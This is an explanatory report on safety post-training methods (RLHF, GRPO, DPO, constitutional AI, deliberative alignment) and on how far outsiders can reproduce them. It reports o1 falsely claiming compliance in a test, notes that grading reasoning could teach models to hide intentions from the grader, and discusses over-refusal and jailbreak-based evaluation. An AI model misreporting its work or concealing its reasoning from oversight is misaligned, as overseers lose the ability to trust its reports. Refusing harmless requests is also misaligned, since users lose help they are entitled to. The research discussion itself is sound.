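# How far safety reinforcement learning depends on a developer's own infrastructure and scale

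## What does a safety training recipe contain, and what does it need to run?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens. The resulting model can continue almost any document, including harmful ones, but it does not consistently follow or refuse instructions. Post-training covers everything the developer does after that, including safety training, which aims to produce a model that refuses to help someone build a bomb but still answers a chemistry student's questions.

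Several developers have published safety recipes. A safety recipe is a procedure for training a model to behave safely, including the data, scoring and training steps. Anthropic described constitutional AI in December 2022, and OpenAI described deliberative alignment in December 2024. Could a university group with a few rented chips and an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, make a safe model by following one of these papers?

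That depends on how much of the result comes from the written steps and how much comes from the company's own models, staff and software. Knowing what happens in a single round of training helps to tell the two apart.

### One pass through the loop

The simplest kind of post-training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate those answers. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), points out that SFT gives every token of every example the same weight. Each token becomes a little more likely, and no example shows the model what to avoid.

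Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on answers it produces itself. The model generates several answers to a prompt, called rollouts, and a grader scores each one. The training software then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, and the loop repeats with the updated model. The grader can be a fixed rule (such as a check that a sum is right), a language model with written instructions, or a reward model. Developers train a reward model on many pairs of answers, each marked to show which answer is better, so that it can score any answer. When people mark the pairs, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF was once nearly the whole of post-training, but the *RLHF Book*, an online textbook, now treats it as one component among several.

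For example, a user might ask which household cleaning products are dangerous to mix. Most people who ask this want to stay safe, but someone who wanted to make a toxic gas could ask it too. The model generates four answers, and the grader scores them 1, 1, 0 and 0.

| Answer | Score | Advantage | After the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the products to keep apart and explains why | 1 | +1 | Likelier |
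| Gives the same warning and adds first-aid advice | 1 | +1 | Likelier |
| Refuses to discuss the subject | 0 | −1 | Less likely |
| Gives quantities for producing the gas | 0 | −1 | Less likely |

The third column comes from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the RL method behind DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. GRPO compares each score $r_i$ with the other scores in its group of $G$ answers:

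$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Even this calculation can be implemented in more than one way, since a program that uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by three instead of four, gets ±0.87 instead of ±1. Only differences within the group matter, so if all four answers had scored the same, the numerators would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompt.

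Training pushes down the refusal and the dangerous answer equally because the grader gave them the same score. Suppose a more cautious grader accepts the refusal and scores the group 1, 1, 1 and 0. The first three answers get an advantage of about +0.58 and the last gets −1.73, so the refusal becomes more likely. Over thousands of prompts, a grader like that trains a model into over-refusal, the habit of refusing harmless requests, even if nothing else in the procedure changes.

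To turn advantages into an update, the software first computes a value for each token $t$ of each answer $i$:

$$m_{i,t}=\min\{A_i\,\rho_{i,t},\ A_i\,\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\}$$

It averages these values over the tokens of each answer and then over the answers in the group, which gives $\bar m$. The update maximizes

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[\bar m]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

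The term $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability that the model in training now gives to token $t$ of answer $i$, divided by the probability that the token had when the model generated it. Clipping limits how far one batch of answers can move the model. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, a token in a good answer stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by 20 percent. Using this ratio assumes that the generating software and the training software compute the same probabilities for the same model, but in practice their results match only approximately.

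The last term is the KL penalty. A model trained on scores alone can drift far from its starting point and produce odd text that the grader overrates. The penalty discourages this drift by comparing the model with a frozen copy of itself, the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. In the basic version that Wang and colleagues derive, the penalty subtracts from an answer's score $\beta$ times the natural logarithm of how many times likelier the answer is than under the reference model. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an answer that has become ten times likelier loses about 0.23.

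Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm for RLHF, keeps four models in memory at once, as Wang and colleagues note: the model in training, the reference model, the reward model, and a value model that predicts how well an answer will score. It also needs new rollouts throughout training. GRPO replaces the value model with the group's average score but still needs the rollouts.

### Learning from pairs instead

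Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids most of this machinery. It needs a fixed set of prompts $x$, each with a better answer $y_w$ and a worse answer $y_l$. The model generates nothing during training, and there is no separate reward model. For each pair, training reduces this loss, where $\sigma$ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right]\right)$$

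At the start, the model and its reference are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss by making the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. The loss depends only on this relative likelihood, so it can fall while both answers become less likely, as long as the worse one's likelihood falls faster.

The setting $\beta$ determines how wide the gap has to be before the loss flattens out. For $\sigma$ to reach 0.9, $\beta$ times the gap must reach about 2.2. That takes a gap of 22 when $\beta$ is 0.1 and 4.4 when $\beta$ is 0.5, so a small $\beta$ lets the model move further from where it began. The learning rate determines how far the weights move at each step. A rate that is too low leaves the old behavior mostly intact after a pass through the data, while one that is too high can damage abilities unrelated to the pairs. Developers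 have to choose these values, called hyperparameters, before training starts, so a group that has the pairs without the values has to search for them.

### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. The work began with a model that Anthropic had already trained, using human feedback, solely to be helpful. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbor's wifi, and this model recommends an app for doing it.

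The supervised stage turns answers like that into training data. The software sends the model a prompt likely to draw out harmful content and records the answer. It then adds an instruction to criticize the answer against a written principle, for instance by identifying ways it is unethical or illegal. After the model responds, the software adds an instruction to rewrite the answer accordingly. It runs this cycle four times for each prompt, each time with a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. Anthropic then fine-tuned a pretrained model on all the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers to keep the model useful.

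In the RL stage, the fine-tuned model generates two answers to each harmful prompt. A second model, the feedback model, receives both answers, a principle, and a multiple-choice question about which answer is less harmful, A or B. The probabilities it assigns to the two letters, such as 0.8 and 0.2, become the training target for that pair. The developer then trains a single reward model (Anthropic calls it a preference model) on these AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness. RL against that reward model produces the final assistant.

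Crowdworkers who talked to the models judged the supervised stage a partial success, since a model trained with that stage alone was less harmless than one trained by RL on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. After the RL stage, the constitutional model was more harmless than both. The recipe therefore needed an RL system to beat the older method on harmlessness.

| Ingredient | What Bai and colleagues give | What is missing from their method sections |
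|---|---|---|
| Base model | Anthropic models of several sizes, the main one with 52 billion parameters; pretraining as in earlier work | The weights; the improvements to the pretrained models since that earlier work |
| Prompts | The size of every set; a source for 42,496 human-written prompts meant to provoke harm | A source for the roughly 1.1 million model-generated prompts |
| Full specification | The principles for revision and for comparison, and the worked examples in the prompts | Nothing of substance |
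| Grader | The labeling procedure; 182,831 AI comparisons and 135,296 human ones | The weights of the feedback model and the reward model |
| RL system | A statement that the pipeline matches earlier RLHF work | The software that generates, scores and updates |
| Settings | For SFT: one pass, batches of 1,024, half the pretraining learning rate | The pretraining learning rate; the RL settings, which match those of an earlier paper |
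| Compute | Counts of prompts and comparisons | Chips, hours and cost |

This is a generous disclosure by the standards of the field. An outsider can read the whole constitution and copy the critique prompts word for word. The gaps are in the models and the infrastructure. Some of the settings are also given only relative to values the reader doesn't have, such as a learning rate described as half of another that isn't disclosed.

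### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), which announced the method of that name, proposed teaching a model the text of the rules directly, so that it wouldn't have to infer them from many examples. In constitutional AI, the assistant has to infer the rules because it never reads the principles in training, although they shape the labels. OpenAI applied the method to its o-series models, which write out a chain of thought (a stretch of reasoning) before they answer.

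The procedure in *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) begins with an o-series model that OpenAI had trained to be helpful without any safety data. Each training prompt carries a safety category. The software inserts the part of the written specification that fits the category, and the model generates a chain of thought that refers to the rules, followed by an answer, so no person writes any of the answers. A grader that can also read the specification then filters out the weak examples. Next, the software deletes the specification from the remaining prompts, and OpenAI fine-tunes the model on the resulting examples, a step the paper calls context distillation. Since the rules are no longer in the prompt, the model can reproduce the reasoning only by storing the rules in its weights.

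An RL stage follows, in which the same grader supplies a reward. According to BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, the grader sees only the prompt and the final answer at this stage. If it also scored the reasoning, training could teach the model to leave bad intentions out of its chain of thought while still acting on them.

That choice may make models less honest. Halstead and Westover argue in a blog post that a grader that cannot see the reasoning cannot tell when a model misreports how it reached an answer, so RL may reward the false report. They tested this by comparing o1 with o1-preview, which they say OpenAI trained without the RL stage. Five prompts told the models to work through a piece of code by hand without skipping steps. According to their table, o1 falsely claimed to have complied in 123 of 150 responses, compared with 61 of 151 for o1-preview. The test is small,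 the percentages in the post's text do not match its table, and the two models may differ in other ways. Still, it is a plausible case of one choice in a training recipe changing how honest the model is.

OpenAI found that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both at resisting jailbreaks (prompts built to get around safety training) and at answering harmless requests. This comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the training recipe, because o1 was already a stronger reasoner than GPT-4o. The paper's ablations, experiments that remove one part of the method at a time, are more informative. Guan and colleagues conclude from them that the fine-tuning stage gives the model a strong starting tendency and that RL refines it. If so, deliberative alignment may lose less than constitutional AI does when an outsider skips RL.

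| Ingredient | What OpenAI gives | What is missing from the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | An o-series model trained for helpfulness only | Its size and weights |
| Prompts | The fact that each has a safety category | Their number, text and source |
| Full specification | A description of policies by category; traces of them in one sample of reasoning | The text of the policies |
| Grader | A reward model that can read the specification, used for filtering and for RL | Which model it is, its instructions and its scoring scale |
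| RL system | The grader's score as an additional reward | The algorithm and the software |
| Settings | None | All of them |
| Compute | The phrase "high-compute RL", from the paper's introduction | Any figure |

The specification matters most here, because it is what the method teaches. The announcement refers to "OpenAI's internal policies" but does not identify them with the Model Spec, the long document OpenAI publishes on how its models should behave. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec has the model follow instructions from users and developers except in specific categories that call for a refusal or a safe completion (OpenAI, 2025). Outsiders cannot check how closely the internal policies match this document. Researchers outside the company have therefore written their own rules, as in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026), or filled the other gaps with public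 components. For example, *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) takes its prompts from a public dataset and uses Meta's open Llama Guard as the grader and GRPO for the RL.

### What the written steps depend on

Both companies have since changed their methods. In 2026 Anthropic reported experiments that trained Claude models on synthetic documents and a small set of chat transcripts. In a paper on GPT-5, OpenAI said its earlier refusal training was brittle because it depended on the intent a prompt seemed to show. The new methods still require someone to generate text, judge it and update a large model. A group that wants to repeat the work depends on the developer, or on a substitute, in five ways.

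The training loop starts with fresh outputs. Bai and colleagues used the same model to write the answer pairs for the reward model and as the starting point for RL. They suspected, but did not test, that this helped because the reward model had learned from answers similar to those it would score, at least early in the run. A group that downloads someone else's answer pairs loses that similarity, and whether this matters for safety is an empirical question.

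The training system is the software and hardware that generates rollouts, scores them, updates the weights and passes the new weights back to the generator. Anthropic cited earlier work for it, and OpenAI did not describe it in its announcement. For a model of 52 billion parameters, several of these jobs have to be spread over many chips, so implementing even a one-line formula is a large engineering project.

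Constitutional AI still needs human labelers, as well as a capable AI judge. AI feedback based on a page of principles replaced human labels for harm, but people still supplied more than 135,000 comparisons for helpfulness. On 438 test comparisons, Bai and colleagues found that larger models were better at picking the more helpful, honest or harmless answer. They concluded that models above 52 billion parameters would probably rival reward models trained on human labels. A group with a small feedback model may be following the same procedure with a worse judge.

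A safety training recipe includes many settings that seem minor but cause problems when they are wrong. When Anthropic let the feedback model reason before choosing between two responses, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, and training on them led to more extreme responses. Anthropic then clamped every probability to between 40 and 60 percent. Too much RL also made models scold users or add stock lines such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers. The value of a step can also depend on model size. Writing a critique before the revision improved harmlessness in small models but made no noticeable difference in large ones. Anthropic published these findings, but it is hard to know how many similar ones it kept internal.

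It is hard to tell from either publication how much compute the training needs, but the counts in Anthropic's paper give a rough idea. Four revisions for each of 182,831 prompts made about 731,000 rewritten answers, each with its own critique, and the helpful examples added another 271,000 answers. All of this text existed before RL began. The RL runs then drew on a pool of about 1.28 million prompts, and the model had to write a new answer each time the training used a prompt.

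## Does safety training have to use the model's own fresh outputs?

Following a safety recipe takes the fewest resources if a group skips the generation step. Public datasets hold tens of thousands of answers to harmful requests, many in pairs with the better answer marked. SFT and DPO can both run directly on such a dataset, so a group could train a model without generating any text of its own.

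Researchers call training on-policy when a model learns from answers it has just produced, and off-policy when the answers come from a different model or an older version of the same one. The case for on-policy training is that a model needs correction on the mistakes it actually makes. Suppose a model refuses a plain request for bomb-making instructions but complies when the user claims to be writing a novel. Another model's dataset may contain thousands of bad answers to plain requests and none that involve novels. Training on that dataset would mostly discourage answers this model rarely gives and leave its weakness in place. The mistakes also change during training. A model that has learned to refuse people posing as novelists may begin to refuse real novelists too, and answers recorded before training started can't include that fault.

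This argument is partly about whether the model wrote the answers itself and partly about how recently it wrote them. Any outsider who can run an open-weight model can collect its answers once, but collecting new ones throughout training takes a full RL system.

### Mixing sources in preference pairs

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, tested which source of answers works best for safety training. They gave six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, the same SFT on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples. They then built several sets of DPO pairs that used the same 10,000 prompts from a public safety dataset and differed only in the source of the answers, and trained each model on each set.

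In the self-generated version, the model wrote several answers to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. In other versions, the reward model chose from a pool of answers by six models of similar size, or by eleven models including GPT-4o. Three versions used no reward model and took the better answer from GPT-4o, a larger open model or the original dataset, automatically treating the model's own answer as the worse one. A final version kept the dataset's original pairs, which human annotators had labeled.

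To measure safety, the researchers gave each trained model 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table gives the attack success rates in percent, so lower is safer.

| Better answer / worse answer | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.1 | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Qwen2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
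|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own best / own worst | 10 | 16 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 29 |
| Best / worst of eleven models | 25 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 30 | 39 |
| Best / worst of six similar models | 39 | 26 | 3 | 17 | 45 | 40 |
| Dataset's original pair | 22 | 27 | 4 | 25 | 35 | 41 |
| Larger open model / own | 47 | 50 | 33 | 62 | 69 | 68 |
| GPT-4o / own | 53 | 56 | 30 | 52 | 66 | 66 |
| Dataset's better answer / own | 51 | 64 | 31 | 56 | 69 | 68 |

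Self-generated pairs produced the safest version of every model, with an average attack success rate of about 14 percent. The three versions that paired a borrowed answer with the model's own averaged between 54 and 57 percent. Self-generated pairs also did better in a second experiment, which used 10,000 prompts from Anthropic's public harmlessness data.

The problem did not show up on general benchmarks. When Wang and colleagues built the same kinds of pairs from general-purpose prompts, each model's average score on five tests of knowledge and reasoning varied by at most two points. A group that used such tests to choose its data could easily pick one of the worst options for safety.

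Some results in the table contradict the case for on-policy data, although others appear to support it. If that case were right, pairing a GPT-4o answer with the model's own answer should work well, because the model is shown its own output as the thing to avoid. Those pairs did badly. On all six models, the dataset's original pairs, in which neither answer came from the model, beat all three versions that combined one of the model's own answers with one from another source. In the clearest comparison, keeping the dataset's better answers and replacing only the worse ones with the model's own raised the average attack success rate from 26 to about 57 percent.

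### Why half-borrowed pairs fail

According to *More is Less*, this happens because the model can identify the better answer by its style. With GPT-4o pairs, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few training steps, while with self-generated pairs it declined slowly. A linear classifier could also tell GPT-4o's answers from the model's own with almost no errors. If every better answer sounds like GPT-4o and every worse one sounds like the model, the model can lower the loss by changing how it sounds, without learning what makes an answer safe.

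Small changes in phrasing throughout an answer can be enough to nearly satisfy the DPO loss. With β at 0.1, as in this study, that takes a gap of about 22, added up over every token in both answers. If each answer has 100 tokens, the probability of each token has to shift by only about 12 percent.

The researchers could not find the feature that lets the classifier tell better answers from worse ones. Matching the average length of the two groups only lowered the attack success rate from 51 to 49 percent. Removing stray formatting raised it to 60 percent, and it was 53 percent when they kept only pairs whose answers were equally relevant to the prompt. Pairs that the classifier could barely separate also gave worse results than pairs in the middle, perhaps because the two answers hardly differed in safety. The researchers suggest that an intermediate level of separability works best, but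 they inferred this from the same results it is meant to explain.

A simpler possibility is that DPO trained the models in the half-borrowed versions away from refusing. Those versions label the model's own answer as worse without checking it. The models had already been through safety SFT, so some of the answers labeled worse were probably good refusals. Wang and colleagues describe a variant in which a reward model checks which answer is better, but their full results table leaves it out.

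The measurements are also too imprecise for the smaller differences to be reliable. With 100 requests, a rate of 30 percent has a standard error of nearly 5 points, so the gap between 27 and 30 percent for Qwen2 could be chance. GPT-4o also gave the top harm score to an answer that described what a hacking script should do but contained no script. The paper includes a cruder measure, which counts an attack as successful unless the answer contains a stock refusal phrase. By that measure, pairs from the eleven-model pool matched or beat self-generated pairs on all six models. The study has no test of over-refusal, so some of the safest models may simply refuse more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones.

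The large gap is hard to dismiss, and it is a practical reason for outsiders not to automatically mark a stronger model's answer as better and their own model's as worse. There is much weaker evidence that training on pairs of the model's own answers works better than training on a well-scored pool of other models' answers.

### Borrowed answers without pairs

SFT doesn't use worse answers, so this shortcut isn't available. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) show in *STAR-1* how well imitating another model's answers can work. They started with about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left 40,961. They then wrote a policy for each of eight categories of harm, gave DeepSeek-R1 each request along with the relevant policy, and had it generate reasoning and an answer. This is the data-generation step of deliberative alignment, but with a public model instead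 of OpenAI's and policies that anyone can read.

GPT-4o rated every example on safety, on whether it applied only the relevant rules, and on the logic of its reasoning. Only 2,368 examples scored 10 out of 10 on all three, and the researchers cut these to 1,000 while keeping a balance of categories and sources. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on those 1,000 examples took 45 minutes on eight A5000 graphics cards, with no RL stage.

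The share of safe answers across four safety benchmarks rose from 35.8 to 90.3 percent for the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) and from 68.4 to 96.1 percent for the largest (32 billion). Average reasoning scores across the five models in the main experiment fell by about one point.

These answers were borrowed, but they weren't foreign to the models that learned from them. All five were R1-Distill models, which DeepSeek had made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's outputs. They already wrote much as R1 does. The paper also includes tests on ordinary chat models without that history, and there the format of the data mattered:

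| Share of safe answers (%) | Before | Trained with R1's reasoning | Trained on R1's answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 45.4 | 93.3 | 79.2 |
| Qwen 7B chat model | 80.7 | 93.8 | 97.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 55.7 | 94.6 | 89.5 |
| Llama 8B chat model | 85.0 | 91.4 | 97.7 |

The borrowed data improved every model, including those developed without R1, but the reasoning models did better with the reasoning left in and the chat models did better without it. The more the data resembled the way a model already answered, the more it helped. An outsider can achieve much of that similarity by editing a public dataset instead of generating a new one.

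Selection mattered more than quantity. Training on 1,000 examples with middling scores gave safety rates 11.9 points lower than training on STAR-1, averaged over two models. SafeChain, an older dataset with 40,000 examples, did worse still. Its answers also came from an outside model, but without explicitly citing a safety policy. This suggests that STAR-1 worked mainly because it combined clear rules with a strict grader.

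The fixed dataset did have the weakness that the on-policy argument predicts. After training, the models refused too many harmless requests that sounded dangerous, and the researchers had to notice this and create up to 915 harmless examples to counter it. With those examples, two test models answered 78.1 percent of such requests, up from 68.9 percent, but their safety rate fell from 94.0 to 90.3 percent. In on-policy RL, a grader that penalizes needless refusals would have automatically lowered the reward for these refusals when they appeared in the rollouts.

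### What the student keeps from its base model

OpenAI's version of deliberative alignment trains a model on reasoning it generated itself. Outsiders often use a stronger public model as the teacher instead, which makes the method distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Pathmanathan and Huang studied this substitution with seven teachers and six students of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using the larger set of 41,000 prompts from which STAR-1 was drawn.

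Distillation usually helped, but unpredictably. The next table gives attack success rates, in percent, for two of the teachers, both R1-Distill models, on WildJailbreak, a set of 2,000 disguised harmful requests.

| Student | Before | After, Llama 8B teacher | After, Qwen 14B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 48.1 | 11.6 | 14.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 51.1 | 26.5 | 20.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 18.7 | 11.0 | 44.1 |
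| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.8 | 25.0 | 25.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 35.4 | 9.8 | 15.4 |

The small Llama model became safer with one teacher and more than twice as vulnerable with the other. Qwen2.5 7B did not become safer on this test, although its attack success rate on a different set of jailbreaks, DAN, fell from 40.5 to 20.0 percent with the Llama teacher. Larger teachers gave safer answers to the training prompts, but they were not reliably better at making a student safe. Learning from a very small teacher, with 1.5 billion parameters, also cut the 14-billion-parameter student's score on general tasks by about half.

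The students also kept some of their old behavior. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt, many of the prompts that had initially led to an unsafe answer led to a safe one more than half the time. On unsafe answers, the student and its base model tended to give each token more similar probabilities, and to have closer internal activations at the last token, than on safe ones. This suggests that distillation added a new way of responding to harmful prompts without removing the old one.

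To test this, the researchers generated eight answers and kept the one whose activations were least like the base model's. Compared with taking a single answer, this cut attack success rates by 28 to 35 percent on three benchmarks but somewhat lowered scores on general tasks. The same method made almost no difference when applied to ordinary instruction-tuned models. The pattern therefore seems to come from teaching a model to reason about safety rather than from fine-tuning in general.

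The study doesn't establish that the borrowed outputs caused this, because it has no comparison in which a student learns from its own policy-guided reasoning. All the training also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones frozen, and this may preserve more of the base model than full training would. A round of reinforcement learning (GRPO) on the students' own rollouts after distillation didn't erase the old behavior either. Choosing the answer least like the base model still cut attack success rates by 22 to 48 percent afterwards.

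### How old can a model's own answers be?

A group that generates its own answers still has to decide how often to replace them. In strictly on-policy RL, every update uses answers generated with the current weights, so the generator or the trainer often sits idle while the other runs. Real systems already depart from strictly on-policy training, partly because of the mismatch between the software used for generation and the software used for training.

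Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes how the South Korean company trained a 102-billion-parameter model with SnapPO, a framework that deliberately departs from the usual setup by splitting RL into separate jobs. The current model writes a batch of answers, typically 8 to 16 per prompt, and the software saves them with the probabilities the model gave them. Graders then score the whole batch and save the scores to disk before training begins. After training, the updated model generates answers for the next batch of prompts. A team can therefore change a grader without generating all the answers again, or run the jobs on different hardware.

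Upstage trained its model first on reasoning, then on human preferences and safety. The second phase used repeated rounds of DPO and covered 38 categories of risk, with rewards for suitable refusals and for safe partial answers. This shows that a company can build safety training around saved outputs at this scale. But Upstage's published results include no safety benchmark, so readers can't tell from them whether using older outputs made the model less safe.

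More direct evidence on age comes from mathematics and programming. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, designed a method called OAPL for answers from an out-of-date copy of the model. GRPO tries to correct for the difference between the current model and the older one. OAPL instead uses the older copy, $\pi_{\mathrm{gen}}$, as a fixed point of comparison and trains the model $\pi$ toward this target for each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$:

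$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{gen}}(y|x)} = r(x,y)-\hat V(x),\qquad \hat V(x)=\beta\log\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}e^{r_i/\beta}$$

If four answers score 1, 1, 0 and 0 and β is 1, $\hat V$ is about 0.62. Subtracting this from each score gives a target of 0.38 for the good answers and −0.62 for the bad ones. The model should therefore make each good answer about 1.46 times as likely as the older copy did, and each bad one about 0.54 times as likely. These targets stay the same however far the model has moved since the copy wrote the answers, which is why the method tolerates delay.

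A 4-billion-parameter model trained with OAPL beat one trained with GRPO on competition mathematics, even though the OAPL generator received new weights only every 50 steps and the GRPO run used answers at most one step old. On programming problems, Ritter and colleagues let the generator fall about 400 updates behind the model being trained and still matched DeepCoder, a public model trained with GRPO. They used roughly 200,000 generated answers, compared with 650,000 for DeepCoder.

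This may not carry over to safety. A program can check mathematical answers or run code, but a safety grader can make mistakes that a model learns to exploit, and old answers won't show that the model has started doing so. OAPL also doesn't make another developer's answers usable. It needs the probability that the generator gave each answer, which a typical downloaded dataset doesn't include, and it assumes that the model starts out identical to the generator.

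*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether safety training needs fresh outputs. It compares three approaches on five reasoning models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, with prompts from the same dataset. The first is SFT on answers from a larger outside model. The second, ThinkSafe, is SFT on answers that the model itself wrote once, before training, under an instruction to refuse harmful requests. The third, OPSA, is the paper's own method and has the model write new answers throughout training.

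In OPSA, a frozen copy of the original model reads each of these answers along with a hidden instruction to refuse if the prompt is harmful and to help if it isn't. Instead of scoring the answer as a whole, training pulls the model's predictions toward the copy's at every token. The researchers found that on harmful prompts the two sets of predictions differed most in the first 10 tokens, where an answer opens with something like "Sure" or with a refusal, and much less after about 30. SFT weights all tokens equally, so most of its training signal comes from text after the decision.

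Fu and colleagues report that OPSA balances safety and reasoning ability better than either alternative. The largest gains were 8.85 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5.49 for one with 0.6 billion. But OPSA differs from ThinkSafe both in using new answers and in correcting them token by token, so some or all of the gain may come from the more detailed correction. A test of freshness alone would have to apply the same token-level correction to answers saved at the start.

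### What an outsider has to supply

None of these results requires the developer's own outputs. The successful methods used text from public models or from the model in training. The hardware was modest by industry standards: Wang, Chen and colleagues ran their experiments on four A100 chips, and OPSA needed two to four. Small groups can also run on-policy RL. In *PolicyAlign* (2026), the GRPO+Policy configuration cut a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's average rate of harmful answers from 19.3 to 5.6 percent. The model's score on XSTest, which tests for over-refusal, fell from 92.0 to 79.4.

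A small set of carefully filtered answers from another model may be enough for a first round of safety training, particularly if they resemble the way the model being trained already writes. Preference pairs are riskier. On current evidence, the safest choice is to take both answers in a pair from the same source and have a grader decide which is better. After the first round, an outsider should generate new answers from the trained model at least occasionally, to find faults such as over-refusal that the original data couldn't contain. No study here shows that safety training needs new answers at every step.

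All of these methods need a reliable judgment of which answers are safe. STAR-1 relied on GPT-4o for this, and the self-generated pairs relied on a reward model. Even OPSA, which has no reward model, depends on the quality of its hidden instruction. The researchers tried 30 candidates and measured how often each one turned an unsafe answer from the frozen copy into a safe one. For the instructions used in training, the rate ranged from 9 to 78 percent. Those with higher rates produced safer models, although the comparison covers only three instructions for each of three models. *EOPSA* (2026), which describes a related method, prints instructions of a few sentences that anyone could copy. One tells the model to refuse without giving partial help, and the other tells it not to refuse or add safety disclaimers. Someone still has to decide in advance which prompts should get which instruction.

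## What does the training system add to the published algorithm, and do open frameworks supply it?

An outsider who has the GRPO formula still needs a training system to run it. The system affects what the model learns as well as how fast it trains, so an outsider with a slower system may not get the same model even with more time. Small numerical errors in the system can ruin a training run.

### The parts of a training system

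The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute, publishes the code and data for its Olmo models along with the weights. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an RL system with these main parts:

| Part | Job | In Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Generating engine | Writes answers to prompts | Many copies of vLLM, a program built for fast text generation |
| Grader | Scores each answer | Automatic checks where possible; a Qwen3 32B model as judge for chat |
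| Training engine | Computes the update and changes the weights | A "learner" spread over several machines |
| Weight transfer | Copies new weights to the generators | After each training step, without stopping generation |
| Queues | Hold prompts and finished answers until another part is ready for them | One in each direction |

Generation and training run in separate programs because generation produces an answer one token at a time, while training can process all the tokens of a finished answer in parallel. Each program keeps its own copy of the model.

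The learner puts prompts in a queue, and the generators take new ones whenever they have room. Answers vary so much in length that if the generators had to finish a whole batch before starting the next, they could waste up to 54 percent of their computing power waiting for the longest ones. Olmo 3's answers averaged 14,628 tokens, with a limit of about 32,000.

Training also runs at the same time as generation, which is called asynchronous RL. When the learner finishes an update, the system loads the new weights into the generators, which then continue their unfinished answers. The beginning of an answer can therefore come from an older version of the model than the end.

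Together, these changes raised Ai2's speed from 881 to 2,949 tokens per second, and about three quarters of the gain came from swapping weights without stopping. Taking new prompts continuously was slower than the old method until the engineers added a background process that kept the queue full. In this case, the better engineering mostly saved time. An early version of the system took about 15 days to train the 7-billion-parameter model with RL, and when Ai2 later repeated the run with the newer version, it took 6 days and got similar performance.

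### How far generation can lag behind

Larger systems need more machinery to move the weights. In *Laminar* (2025), the trainer sends new weights to a relay and immediately goes back to training. That relay passes them to other relays, and each generator, when ready, collects the latest copy from the relay on its own machine.

Developers also set different limits on how old an answer can be and still be used for training. The system in *Motif 3* (2026) labels each answer with the version of the weights that produced it and discards any more than one training step old. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a report on a trillion-parameter reasoning model, gives a limit of 40 steps.

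The lag also affects other settings. In Microsoft's training run, the longest answers were usually for the hardest problems, and they were also the most out of date by the time the trainer used them. To keep training stable, Microsoft lowered the learning rate by 10 percent when it allowed longer answers. A group that copied the paper's learning rate but had a slower generator could end up with the wrong setting.

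### Prompts that teach nothing

The training system also determines which answers contribute to training. GRPO provides no training signal from a prompt when all the answers get the same score, and in safety training this happens more often as the model improves. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) identifies the resulting weak signal, rather than the safety objective, as the method's main limitation.

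Suppose a model answers harmful requests safely 99 percent of the time, and a grader scores each answer as safe or unsafe. With eight answers per prompt, the chance that all of them are safe is 0.99 to the eighth power, or about 92 percent. In a batch of 64 prompts, only about five would then teach the model anything.

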